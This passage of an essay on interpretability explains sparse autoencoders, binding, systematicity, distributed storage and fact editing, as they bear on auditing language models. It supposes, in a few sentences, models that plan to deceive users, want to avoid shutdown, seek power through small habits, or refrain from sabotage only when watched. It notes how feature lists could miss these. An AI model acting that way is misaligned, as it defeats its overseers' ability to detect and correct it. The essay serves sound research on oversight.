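Even if a model has reusable parts, a decomposition method may not return them. Smith gives the example of a model with three colour features and three shape features. A large enough sparse autoencoder could learn nine atoms, one for each coloured shape, although six would be enough. Training encourages this because it rewards descriptions with few active atoms, and a red circle needs two active atoms in the set of six but only one in the set of nine. Researchers could label all nine correctly and still not notice that the model reuses "red".

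A correct list of a model's parts still leaves out their combinations. The largest dictionary in Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million atoms, which form about 5.8 × 10^14 pairs. At a million per second, checking every pair would take about 18 years, and checking every group of three would take about 200 million years. Most of these combinations probably never occur, and most of the rest are presumably harmless. But an auditor can skip them only if conclusions about the parts also hold for the combinations.

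### Sets of features and sentences

Many thoughts, unlike the combinations discussed so far, are not determined by their parts alone. If a model represents "John loves Mary" by adding up directions for John, loving and Mary, it gets exactly the same activations for "Mary loves John", because the order of addition makes no difference. The compositional code has the same problem when there are two objects. A red circle and a blue square turn on "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", and so do a blue circle and a red square. Recording which item fills which role is called binding.

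*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that matters for safety. A model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as the user's plan to deceive the model, but an auditor would worry about the two for very different reasons. The auditor could not tell them apart from a list of active features that omits binding.

Fodor and Pylyshyn warned against treating features as if they were constituents. Connectionists often described concepts as sets of microfeatures, which are finer properties that may not correspond to any word. The concept of a bachelor might consist of being adult, human, male and unmarried, and the concept of a cup might include having a handle. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that "has a handle" is not part of the concept of a cup in the way that the word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary". The features describe what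 a cup is, but not how the concept combines with others to form a thought.

They add in a footnote that whether there are such features has no bearing on the choice between classical and connectionist architecture. Classical theorists had themselves long analysed speech sounds, vision and word meanings into features. Finding thousands of features in a language model is good evidence that the model represents many properties, but it does not show that the model has constituents, so it doesn't settle the debate.

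Some connectionists had suggested solving the binding problem by adding features for roles. "John loves Mary" would then be the set "John-subject", "loves" and "Mary-object". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that this fails when there are two relationships. The set for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" is the same as the set for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because "Mary-object" is the same feature whether Mary is loved or hated. Adding a feature for being the person who hates Sally, another for being the person who loves Mary, and so on would fix this, but the number of basic features would then approach the number of sentences. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Even these more specific features would not distinguish "John loves Mary because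 Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

An audit could list features of this kind for a small enough language, but this would have no advantage over listing the sentences.

### Smolensky's tensor products

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist and leading connectionist, proposed a better solution. He represents each filler (such as John) and each role (such as subject) as a list of numbers, and binds a filler to its role by multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role. The result is a grid of numbers called a tensor product. He then adds together the grids for all the pairs in a sentence.

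For example, let John be (1, 0), Mary (0, 1), subject (1, 1) and object (1, −1). We can ignore "loves", which is the same in both sentences. John as subject gives a grid with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and Mary as object gives one with rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). The grids for the two sentences are the following sums.

| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Second row | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

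The two grids differ, although both are built from the same four lists. Adding the lists without multiplying would have given (3, 1) for both sentences. We can also find who does the loving by averaging the two numbers in each row. The first grid gives (1, 0), which is John, and the second gives (0, 1), which is Mary. Taking half the difference between the two numbers gives the object instead. This procedure, called unbinding, is exact as long as no role's list is a weighted sum of the others.

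The scheme does much of what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. A network that can form one of these grids has all the parts of the other. The main drawback is size, since binding two lists of 1,000 numbers each produces a grid of a million. A network can compress the grid to fit its space, but unbinding then becomes approximate.

Fodor and McLaughlin objected to Smolensky's account in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990). In a classical machine, they argued, the symbol "John" is physically present whenever "John loves Mary" is, so it can affect what happens next. In Smolensky's network, only the grid is present. We can describe the grid as a sum that includes John, but the network contains no separate pattern for John that could cause anything. They also objected, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had, that showing how a network can be systematic doesn't explain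 why minds always are.

The natural reply to the first objection is that a network does not need a separate pattern for John. Averaging the numbers in a row is a weighted sum, which is what the next layer computes. If we change who the subject is, the numbers change, and so can the network's response. This seems to be all the causal influence needed to predict behaviour. The second objection is harder to answer by argument alone, because it depends on whether training reliably produces networks of this kind. Classicists were not persuaded in any case. According to *On being systematically connectionist*, which discusses models from the late 1980s and early 1990s, no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity in a non-classical way.

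An auditor has a different worry about the missing pattern, which is that John has no single direction. If we write the grid as a list of four activations, John as subject is the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) and John as object is (1, −1, 0, 0). These are at right angles, so geometrically they have no more in common than any two unrelated features. They share a plane, formed by the first two activations, rather than a direction.

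### Spurious features and hidden ones

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show how this would look in a sparse autoencoder. They fitted tensor products to six models' activations on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. From these tensor products they calculated an autoencoder directly, with one atom for each pair of a word and a role. It accounted for 96% of the variation in the activations on average, nearly as much as autoencoders trained in the usual way. Its atoms also matched their intended meanings well. In a typical comparison, an atom was at least 95% likely to be more active on a sentence that contained its pair than on one that did not.

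There are 159 such pairs, made from 82 words and three roles. A list could describe all 159 atoms correctly without showing that "actor as subject" and "actor as object" involve the same word. Zhang and McCoy see this as a reason to look for further structure inside dictionaries of features. But they knew the structure of their sentences in advance, and recovering it would be much harder with millions of atoms and all kinds of text.

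Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas had predicted problems of this sort in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. They consider a layer that adds information about the previous word to the activations for the current word. If x is the current word's features and y is the previous word's, the result might be x + Ay, where A is a matrix of weights that moves y's features to new directions. An autoencoder trained on such sums would probably find every feature twice, once for the current word and once for the previous one. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features.

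Echo features would lengthen the list, and they could also mislead researchers who try to change a model's behavior. Suppose researchers want to stop a model from producing toxic text. They train a probe on the last word of each prompt, which happens to be a harmless word like "the", so the probe finds an echo feature, the direction for toxicity in the previous word. The probe predicts toxic text well, but subtracting this direction doesn't remove the separate direction for toxicity in the current word, which may have more influence on what the model writes next.

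Composition can also hide features. If a model binds features by multiplication, m features can produce up to m² directions, so a thousand features could produce a million. An autoencoder's training data might contain "inspiring" and "architecture" often enough for it to learn an atom for each, but "inspiring architecture" too rarely for it to learn one for the pair. Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "dark matter" for features that standard methods miss in this way. They describe their arguments as conjectural, and they worked with idealised models. Still, they noticed that an early dictionary had separate atoms for prepositions in scientific writing and prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general atom for English prepositions. They also suggest that the catalogue would become shorter and better organised if researchers could factor such atoms into their ingredients.

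Some features may need more than one direction even without binding. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that certain language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. An autoencoder could give each day its own atom, but the seven entries would leave out the fact that Monday follows Sunday, which the model needs to work out the day after tomorrow. An auditor could treat the whole circle as one part, provided the method for finding parts isn't limited to single directions.

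### Do trained models bind by multiplication?

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks develop tensor products without being designed to. They fitted a tensor product formula to a network's activations, replaced the activations with the formula's output, and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right answer.

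They began with small networks that reversed lists of letters. The formula bound each letter to its position, counted from both ends of the list. In all ten copies of one type of network, the answers stayed correct at least 99.98% of the time. A formula that recorded only which letters were present did poorly. But it worked well when they trained networks to put the letters into alphabetical order, a task where the original order is irrelevant. This suggests that the method does not find structure everywhere.

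In seven language models, the researchers looked at the activations for the full stop at the end of a sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from these activations. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network also did this perfectly from the formula's output. With more varied sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar. The researchers also replaced one model's activations for entire inputs in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar, and its behaviour stayed largely the same.

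Two further results bear on Fodor and McLaughlin's objections. The researchers edited the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, and the model behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". So the binding affects behaviour, even without a separate pattern for each word. A formula fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject also worked for sentences in which it was, which would be surprising if the model had a separate, unrelated feature for every pair of word and role. The same kind of structure appeared in models from several developers, so it is apparently not an accident of one training run, although this falls short of the guarantee that Fodor and McLaughlin wanted.

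It is less clear how much this helps an auditor. McCoy and colleagues had to supply the words and roles themselves, and they chose tasks in which these were fairly obvious. The roles in a plan to deceive someone over several weeks are not obvious. On complex sentences, the reconstructing network often did better with the formula's output than with the real activations. The researchers take this to mean that the model implements the structure imperfectly, with noise, but an auditor would want to know whether the part of the activations that the formula misses really is noise.

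### Binding with tags

Models can also bind by addition rather than multiplication. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and then asked which city Bob lives in. They found that the model adds a kind of tag to its activations. Alice and France get one tag and Bob and Thailand another, and the model answers by finding the country whose tag matches Bob's.

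They tested this by swapping the countries' tags. They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 passages, added it to the activations for France and subtracted it from those for Thailand. Before the swap, the model answered at least 99% of the questions correctly. Afterwards, it gave the original answers at most 3% of the time, because it now matched Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the names' tags instead had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

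The tags seem fairly general. In a harder version with three people, the model was right 88% of the time with tags from the same task, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with tags from a task with longer descriptions. Guessing would give 33%. Every sufficiently large model that Feng and Steinhardt studied used tags, but they also describe one question-answering task in which a different mechanism did the binding.

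A tag is awkward to list as a feature. It marks only that two things, such as "Alice" and "France", belong together, so an auditor might see nothing in common among the texts that activate it. Feng and Steinhardt also found that the tags are not a fixed set, because many weighted sums of tags work as tags too, as long as the tags in use are far enough apart. Wattenberg and Viégas fear that tags could be effectively random from one text to the next, which would leave an autoencoder with nothing to find. That may be too pessimistic, since an average over 500 passages would not have worked if the tags had varied that much.

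Later work complicates this account. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that, in experiments on nine models and ten tasks, models combined three ways of retrieving the right item: using its position in the passage, using the item it is paired with, and using a pointer to the item itself. Position works well near the beginning and end of a passage but is unreliable in the middle. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a region of activation space that records relationships and keeps its overall layout when researchers shuffle parts of the passage. The region's location changes between contexts, though in a consistent way, so a catalogue of fixed directions might describe it poorly.

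If we know how a model binds items together, we can read the relationships between them as well as the items themselves. Feng, Steinhardt and Stuart Russell built propositional probes, which identify the items in a passage and then use the binding information to combine them into statements. Suppose a passage says that the CEO lives in Canada, the nurse lives in Singapore, and the person living in Canada is female. A good probe should return that the CEO is female, whatever stereotypes the model may have absorbed. Statements like this are closer to what an auditor wants than a list of active features. But someone has to decide in advance which relationships to look for, whereas a complete list was appealing because it might reveal dangers nobody had thought of.

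Not every kind of probe can detect binding. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) argues that linear probes are insufficient, because separating all the possible combinations with weighted sums may take exponentially many dimensions. The neuron that could not select black circles and white triangles is a small example of this. Probes that multiply activations together can detect some bindings that linear probes miss.

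### A readable list without roles

Dawlah and colleagues tested whether a readable list of concepts includes binding. They used the J-lens, a recent method which assigns each word in a model's vocabulary a direction that makes the model more likely to say that word. The most active directions form a list of concepts that people can read while the model is working. The researchers gave three models sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, varying who did what to whom, the word order and the grammar. They then trained probes to tell whether a given person was acting or being acted upon.

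| What the probe could use | Accuracy in the three models |
|---|---|
| All activations at the end of the sentence | 98–99% |
| Activations without the sixteen most active J-lens directions | 95–98% |
| Sixteen random directions | 59–64% |
| The sixteen most active J-lens directions | 57–59% |

Guessing would give 50%. The models clearly had information about who did what, but the readable list contained hardly any of it, no more than a random selection of the same size did. Nonlinear probes did not help. Someone monitoring the model through this list might see "model", "user" and "deceive" without knowing who was deceiving whom.

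The result covers only one kind of list. The J-lens has directions for words, but a sparse autoencoder could in principle find atoms for pairs of words and roles, as in Zhang and McCoy's construction. In only one of the three models, removing the ten most active J-lens directions from the activations for a person's name greatly reduced accuracy on who did what, from 99% to 74%, while recall of other facts about the people held up. So these directions can matter for binding even if a probe cannot read the roles from them. Even with all the activations, a probe trained at the end of the sentence on doctors, nurses, teachers and students did worse than chance on drivers and passengers, so it had not found a general direction for "the one who acts".

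### Systematic systems and listable ones

Comparing four systems shows that a network can be systematic without having parts that an auditor can list, and vice versa.

| System | Is it systematic? | Can an auditor list its parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Only if someone has filled in every entry | Yes, but the list has an entry for every item |
| Classical program | Yes, by default | Its symbols, but not the rules wired into it |
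| Compositional code | Yes for single objects, but it needs binding for several | Yes, and the list is short |
| Dense code | Only if later layers have learned to treat the patterns systematically | Only whole patterns, since there are no smaller parts |

A lookup table's parts are the easiest to list, but we have the least reason to expect a lookup table to behave systematically. A system that uses a dense code can behave systematically even though its parts are hard to list. Chalmers's second network, for example, did so without having a separate item for John.

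A classical program has both properties to some extent, which may be why people confuse them. But a list of its symbols would be the same whether it contained "John loves Mary" or "Mary loves John". The compositional code has the same limitation when there are two objects. A model can solve the problem with tensor products or tags, but what these add is hard to include in a list of concepts.

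## Whether everything a network knows has a part of its own

Tensor products and tags concern what a model represents at one moment, but most of what it knows is not in use at that moment. A model that can name the capital of Mongolia doesn't represent Ulaanbaatar while fixing a spreadsheet, so the knowledge must lie in its weights. On the separateness assumption, each piece of knowledge is stored in its own part of the network. On the opposing view, holism about storage, each piece is spread over the same weights as all the others.

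### Beliefs that come one at a time

The best-known argument for holism about storage comes from a dispute about whether beliefs exist. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) began with folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. They argued that this practice treats beliefs as "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable" states that help cause behaviour and other beliefs. They called this cluster of claims propositional modularity.

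If beliefs are discrete, a person can gain or lose just one. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A person can also reason from one belief without using another. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about which one he used.

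Many older computer models of memory store each piece of knowledge in a separate part. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node with links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the rest, and this separation would make the network easy to audit.

### A network that knows sixteen things

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that seemed to have no separate part for each thing it knew. It had 16 input units, four hidden units (the ones between input and output) and one output unit. Eight of the inputs encoded an animal and the other eight a property, so "dogs have fur" was 11000011 followed by 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "fish have fleas", until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The training method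 was backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network stores all sixteen answers in 68 weights and five biases, which are adjustable offsets.

No weight in this network is dedicated to a single proposition. Each answer depends on many weights, all of which also contribute to many other answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition helped cause an answer.

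They then trained a second network in the same way, with "fish have eggs" as a seventeenth proposition. Adding a proposition to a semantic network would mean adding one node and its links. But these two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new proposition. Both networks could model someone who believes that dogs have fur, as could countless others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. Ramsey and colleagues could find nothing in the units and weights that all these networks would have in common. If they are right, a catalogue of one model's parts may be little help with another model.

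They argued that if the best account of human memory turns out to be a network of this kind, then beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, does not. They did not argue that human memory is like this, and they called their networks "tiny toys". They also pointed out that anyone who finds it absurd to deny beliefs can use the argument against this kind of connectionism instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related objection that networks in which activation flows only forwards are too weak to explain short-term memory, so the example does not show that beliefs are absent from a network capable of human thought.

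For an auditor, too, the answer depends on whether language models store knowledge in this way. This is an empirical question, and it is much easier to investigate in models than in people.

### How shared weights can hold separate facts

Some critics replied that each of the sixteen propositions might have its own part of the network that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that someone looking at the memory could not find the sentence. Yet someone who understood the system could erase that sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they could not rule out a hidden code like this in their network, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to the critics to show that one was likely.

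For a much smaller example of such a code, suppose a network has two weights and has to recall one number for each animal. It multiplies each number in the input by the corresponding weight and adds the results. The input is (1, 1) for dogs, (1, −1) for cats and (1, 0) for fish.

| Animal | Answer with weights 4 and 2 | Answer with weights 6 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Cats | 2 | 2 |
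| Fish | 4 | 6 |

Both weights contribute to the answers for dogs and cats, so neither weight is "the dog weight". But the answer for dogs depends only on the sum of the weights, and the answer for cats only on their difference. Raising both weights by 2 changes what the network stores about dogs but not what it stores about cats. The fact about cats also plays no part when the network answers a question about dogs, since changing the weights from 4 and 2 to 5 and 1 would change the answer for cats from 2 to 4 and leave the answer for dogs at 6. If we compared the weights before and after raising both by 2, we would find differences everywhere, as Ramsey and colleagues did, even though only the fact about dogs had changed.

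The example also shows that separation has a limit. Two weights can hold only two independent facts, and the fact about fish is a third, so the edit to dogs also changes the answer for fish. Whether a real network resembles the first two rows or the third depends on how much it stores and how much its inputs overlap. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, which make a clean separation harder to find.

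Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, replied with an actual network. They took the original argument to depend on the idea that, if the units and connections encoding one representation are active, everything else encoded in them must be active too, and they presented their network as a counterexample. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes it as a very simple network in which one representation can come or go by itself, even though it is spread over the network.

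Ramsey replied that no feature of their network was really both discrete and distributed. In the two-weight example, the disagreement is partly over what counts as a feature. The individual weights are shared, while their sum and difference are separate. An auditor could accept either as a part, provided some method could find it. Parameter decomposition looks for such parts by trying to split a network's weights into components.

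### Looking in the activations instead

Other critics suggested that beliefs might be patterns of activation, since each proposition produces its own pattern in the network. Given "dogs have fur", for example, the first network's four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues objected that beliefs persist after these patterns disappear. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it. People also hold many beliefs at once, whereas a network has at most one overall pattern of activation at a time.

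The critics next proposed that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern, much as a sugar cube is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that dispositions last, but argued that these dispositions are not separate causes. They saw no way to say that, when the network responds to one proposition, its disposition to respond to a second plays a role while its disposition to respond to a third does not.

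Egan thinks it is a mistake to want the same account for beliefs in use and beliefs in storage. The current pattern of activation might explain a belief affecting behaviour now, while the connection strengths and training history explain the rest. She adds that classical theories have the same difficulty. Even a machine full of symbols has too few to hold a separate one for everything a person believes, so classicists also treat many stored beliefs as dispositions.

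This is a good defence of beliefs, but it only partly helps an auditor. Sparse autoencoders learn from activations, so they can find a piece of knowledge only if some text makes the model use it. If a model would behave badly under a condition that no text in the sample resembles, the relevant pattern may never have occurred when researchers collected activations, and would then exist only as a disposition in the weights.

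The pattern a network uses for one thing may also vary with context. Egan discusses an example from Smolensky, in which a network represents coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar. The part of the pattern that stands for coffee is different each time, and the versions share only a family resemblance. The philosopher Martin Davies argued that anyone who has a concept must use the same inner state whenever they apply it, so a mind built like this would have no concepts. Egan replies that ordinary talk about concepts doesn't require this. But an auditor who wants a single entry for coffee needs the versions to share something that a method can detect.

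The Stanford Encyclopedia describes measures that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell devised for comparing activation patterns across networks with different structures. By these measures, networks trained on the same task developed strongly similar patterns. So networks that agree about dogs may have something in common in how their activation patterns relate to one another, even if their weights look unrelated.

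### Which belief did the work?

The philosopher Andy Clark tried to identify the active belief without looking for any separate part. As Stich (1991) describes it in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark's test is whether the person would have acted without the belief. Suppose I see a car crash and dial 999. My belief that there had been a crash was a cause, because I wouldn't have called without it, but my belief that cats have fur was not, because I would have called anyway.

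Stich replied that the test fails when a person has two sufficient reasons. Suppose Clouseau drew his conclusion from his belief about the train. If he hadn't had that belief, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly show that the belief about the train was not a cause. Stich thought cases like this were common, because people often have several beliefs that would lead to the same conclusion.

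Auditors face the same problem when they test a feature by removing it. Suppose a model has two reasons to decline to sabotage some code, that sabotage is harmful and that somebody might be watching, and either reason is enough. If an auditor removes only the "somebody is watching" feature, the model still declines, and the auditor might conclude that surveillance has no influence on it. Removing both features would expose the mistake, but the auditor has to know which features to pair.

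Clark later moved further from the idea that each belief has its own part inside a network. In *Dealing in Futures*, he considers whether a region of a network's activation space could stand for a single belief, such as that a mouse is eating sesame seeds, but he thinks it is unrealistic to expect this of single networks. A creature as capable as a person would have many networks, each handling a fragment of a task that ordinary language treats as one. On his view, to say that someone believes something is to describe what the whole creature can do. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, quotes Clark as rejecting the idea that folk psychology must treat beliefs as "straightforwardly causally potent". To avoid counting everything that behaves like a believer, such as a robot working from an enormous lookup table, Clark added that a believer must have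 conscious experiences and be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept. Stich doubted that his cat could make such a judgment, though his family was sure that the cat had beliefs.

Egan accepts that beliefs are causes but denies that each needs its own part of the network. She rejects the original argument's inference from "no separate structure represents this proposition" to "the representation of this proposition causes nothing", because a cause can be spread out. Geneticists say that a particular gene causes sickle cell anaemia. Egan thinks it very unlikely that the complicated chemical structure realising this gene has any special status in biochemistry, but the gene is still a distinct item in genetics. Beliefs could likewise be distinct in psychology without being distinct in a description of units and weights.

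These replies may well save beliefs, but not all of them keep the separable parts that the auditor needs. Forster and Saidel identify such parts inside the network, but Clark and Egan argue that there need not be any. If Clark and Egan are right, we could truthfully say that a model believes it is being tested, or wants to avoid being shut down, even though nothing in its activations or weights corresponds to the belief or desire, and the auditor's list could be accurate without including either.

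### Knowledge with no item standing for it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this sort of knowledge tacit representation. It shows in what a system does, but no internal item stands for it. The network trained on sixteen propositions is a modest example. It correctly accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", though neither was in its training data, so a list of the sixteen propositions would leave out both.

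Dennett uses a regress argument to show that some knowledge must be tacit. Suppose a chess player decides on a legal move by consulting a mental picture of the board. Something still has to work out the legal moves on that inner board, which is much the same problem as before. If applying each piece of knowledge required another explicit representation, the regress would never end. A player may well have an inner board, but the knowledge of how knights move might consist only of circuits and habits that produce the right moves.

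Smith used this idea against the strong feature hypothesis, citing the chess program AlphaZero as one example. AlphaZero combines a network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Some facts about a position can be read directly from the network. But suppose the program prefers one move to another because a very deep search gave it a better expected result. A variable records which move the program chose, but there may be no place that records why. The reason is spread over the whole search, so an auditor would not find it in even a perfect list of the network's features.

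His other case is an organism such as a bacterium. Natural selection has given it many separate behaviours that together are quite effective at spreading its genes. We can predict a good deal of what it does by treating it as though spreading its genes were its goal, even though nothing inside it represents that goal. We could refuse to call this representation, but the behaviours would be just as effective.

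Both cases matter to someone looking for a dangerous goal. A model might have a hundred habits, such as requesting slightly more access than it needs or preferring plans that keep its options open. Each could look harmless alone, but together they could amount to seeking power. An auditor who searched for a "seek power" feature might find only one that activates on text about dictators.

Deception is a harder case to judge. A salesperson who has learned to sound confident can mislead customers without thinking about what they believe, and a model could acquire a similar habit if people rewarded confident answers. Sustained deception in unfamiliar situations seems to require keeping track of the truth, of what the other person believes, and of what would expose the deception. A model probably could not do all this flexibly without representing at least some of it, so a search for features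 is more likely to find this kind of deception than a misleading habit. But this argument only shows what is likely, and a guarantee would have to cover habits too.

The examples also don't show that language models work like AlphaZero. Smith said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. He also thought that finding explicit representations is useful for showing that a model has some worrying property, but he objected to treating their absence as proof that the model has no such property.

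### Editing a single fact

Language models allow a more direct test of holism about storage, because researchers can try to change one fact and see what else changes. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model stores a fact, using a procedure called causal tracing. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which the answer is Seattle. They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer gave the right answer. Finally, they restored the original activations one place at a time to see which of them brought the answer back. Restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last part of the subject's name, had an especially strong effect.

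They took this as evidence that certain weight matrices in those layers act as a memory, which receives a pattern for the subject and returns information about it. To edit a fact, they calculated a change to one such matrix:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

Here W is the old matrix, v determines which inputs the change responds to, and u determines what it adds to the output. They chose u and v so that the pattern for, say, the Eiffel Tower would lead to "Rome", with as little effect as possible on other patterns. The change generally alters every weight in the matrix slightly, like the edit that turned 4 and 2 into 6 and 4. The method worked well on their tests, and the model usually still gave the new answer when they rephrased the question.

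So it is possible to change one fact despite shared weights, but it is less clear that the researchers had found the fact's own place in the network. If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers it identifies. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found almost no relation for the standard editing task. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing gave little sign of the fact, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did. In one of several variants of the task, tracing had some connection with success, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

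One explanation is that tracing shows where information about the subject passes through the model, while an edit only has to insert a new answer somewhere before the output. If so, a successful edit might override the old fact without removing it. An auditor who changed a model's answer could not conclude from this alone that the old fact was gone, or that it had ever been stored where they made the edit.

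Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing a fact in a model also updates the facts that follow from it. For example, a model given the new fact that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also identify Jack as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. The editing methods they tested often failed to make these changes consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

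Even in people, facts are connected to one another. Egan made this point about the claim that Henry could forget one thing and nothing else. If Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he has unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by telephone. Propositional modularity therefore needs some qualification before we apply it to anyone. Changing one fact in a network should also change related facts, but it is hard for an auditor to tell these changes from damage.

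Later work has improved the methods and made the tests harder. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) restricts each change to directions that have no effect on a sample of knowledge the researchers want to keep, much as raising both weights by 2 had no effect on cats. This protects the sampled knowledge, and other knowledge to the extent that it resembles the sample. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that earlier evaluations had greatly overstated how well editing worked. Many had given the model the correct earlier words of the answer while testing whether it could produce the next one. When the model had to write the whole answer itself, single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with the 96.8% reported before. When the researchers made edits one after another, the methods they tested failed badly after only 1,000.

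The methods may have caused some of these failures, since a clumsy edit can do damage even where the facts are separate. But 1,000 facts are a tiny part of what a language model has learned, and the assumption that facts are separate applies to all of it.

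## Whether any method finds one complete list

Even if everything a model has learned has its own part, an auditor still needs a method that finds all the parts and a way to tell when it has found them all. Most of the evidence about this comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called atoms. An autoencoder's full set of atoms is its dictionary, and researchers have trained dictionaries ranging from a few hundred atoms to tens of millions.

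These dictionaries differ from one another and are incomplete. This may be because of the method, in which case a better one could still produce the auditor's list. Or the model may have no single list of features, in which case better methods won't help.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a very small language model. The layer they studied had 512 neurons. They recorded its activations 8 billion times and trained autoencoders on the records. For each record x, which is a list of 512 numbers, the autoencoder goes through three steps:

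1. The encoder works out how active each atom is. For atom i, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds an offset, and replaces a negative result with zero. The result is fᵢ.
2. The decoder multiplies each atom's direction dᵢ, an arrow of length one, by fᵢ. It adds up the results and a fixed offset b to get a reconstruction, x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
3. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

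The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the record and its reconstruction, so it rewards accuracy. The second is the total activity of the atoms multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. It rewards low activity, which in practice leaves most atoms at zero on any given text. Raising λ makes the reconstruction sparser and less accurate. Many newer autoencoders use the TopK design, which drops the second term and keeps only the k most active atoms for each record, where k might be 64.

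Neither term rewards atoms that people can understand or that the model uses. Researchers hope that both properties will emerge as side effects of sparsity. Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple measurement of whether an autoencoder was working, and found nothing satisfactory.

Bricken and colleagues turned to autoencoders partly because building models without superposition, one of the alternatives Elhage and colleagues had proposed, had failed. They found that neurons can mix features even in such models. In a simple example, a neuron is either on or off, and each of four equally common features, A to D, is followed by a different word. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts the next word perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise gives three words equal probability, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always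 gives two words equal probability, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two features.

### When the data determine the features

Mathematicians who study compressed sensing have shown that the activity of thousands of atoms can be recovered from 512 numbers, even though many combinations of atoms add up to the same activations, if only a few atoms are active at once and their directions are not too alike. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, describe a test by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, who made artificial activations by adding up known directions. A sparse autoencoder recovered those directions closely, but only with the right λ and the right number of atoms. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so these settings can't be checked against them.

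*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives conditions under which the data determine the features, even if there are more features than neurons and their number is unknown. Each record must contain only a few features, and the features' directions must be nearly at right angles. Even then, an autoencoder may not find these features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery only for features so rare that almost no record contains more than one of them. Ordinary text has many more features per record, since a single word can be French, legal and sarcastic at once.

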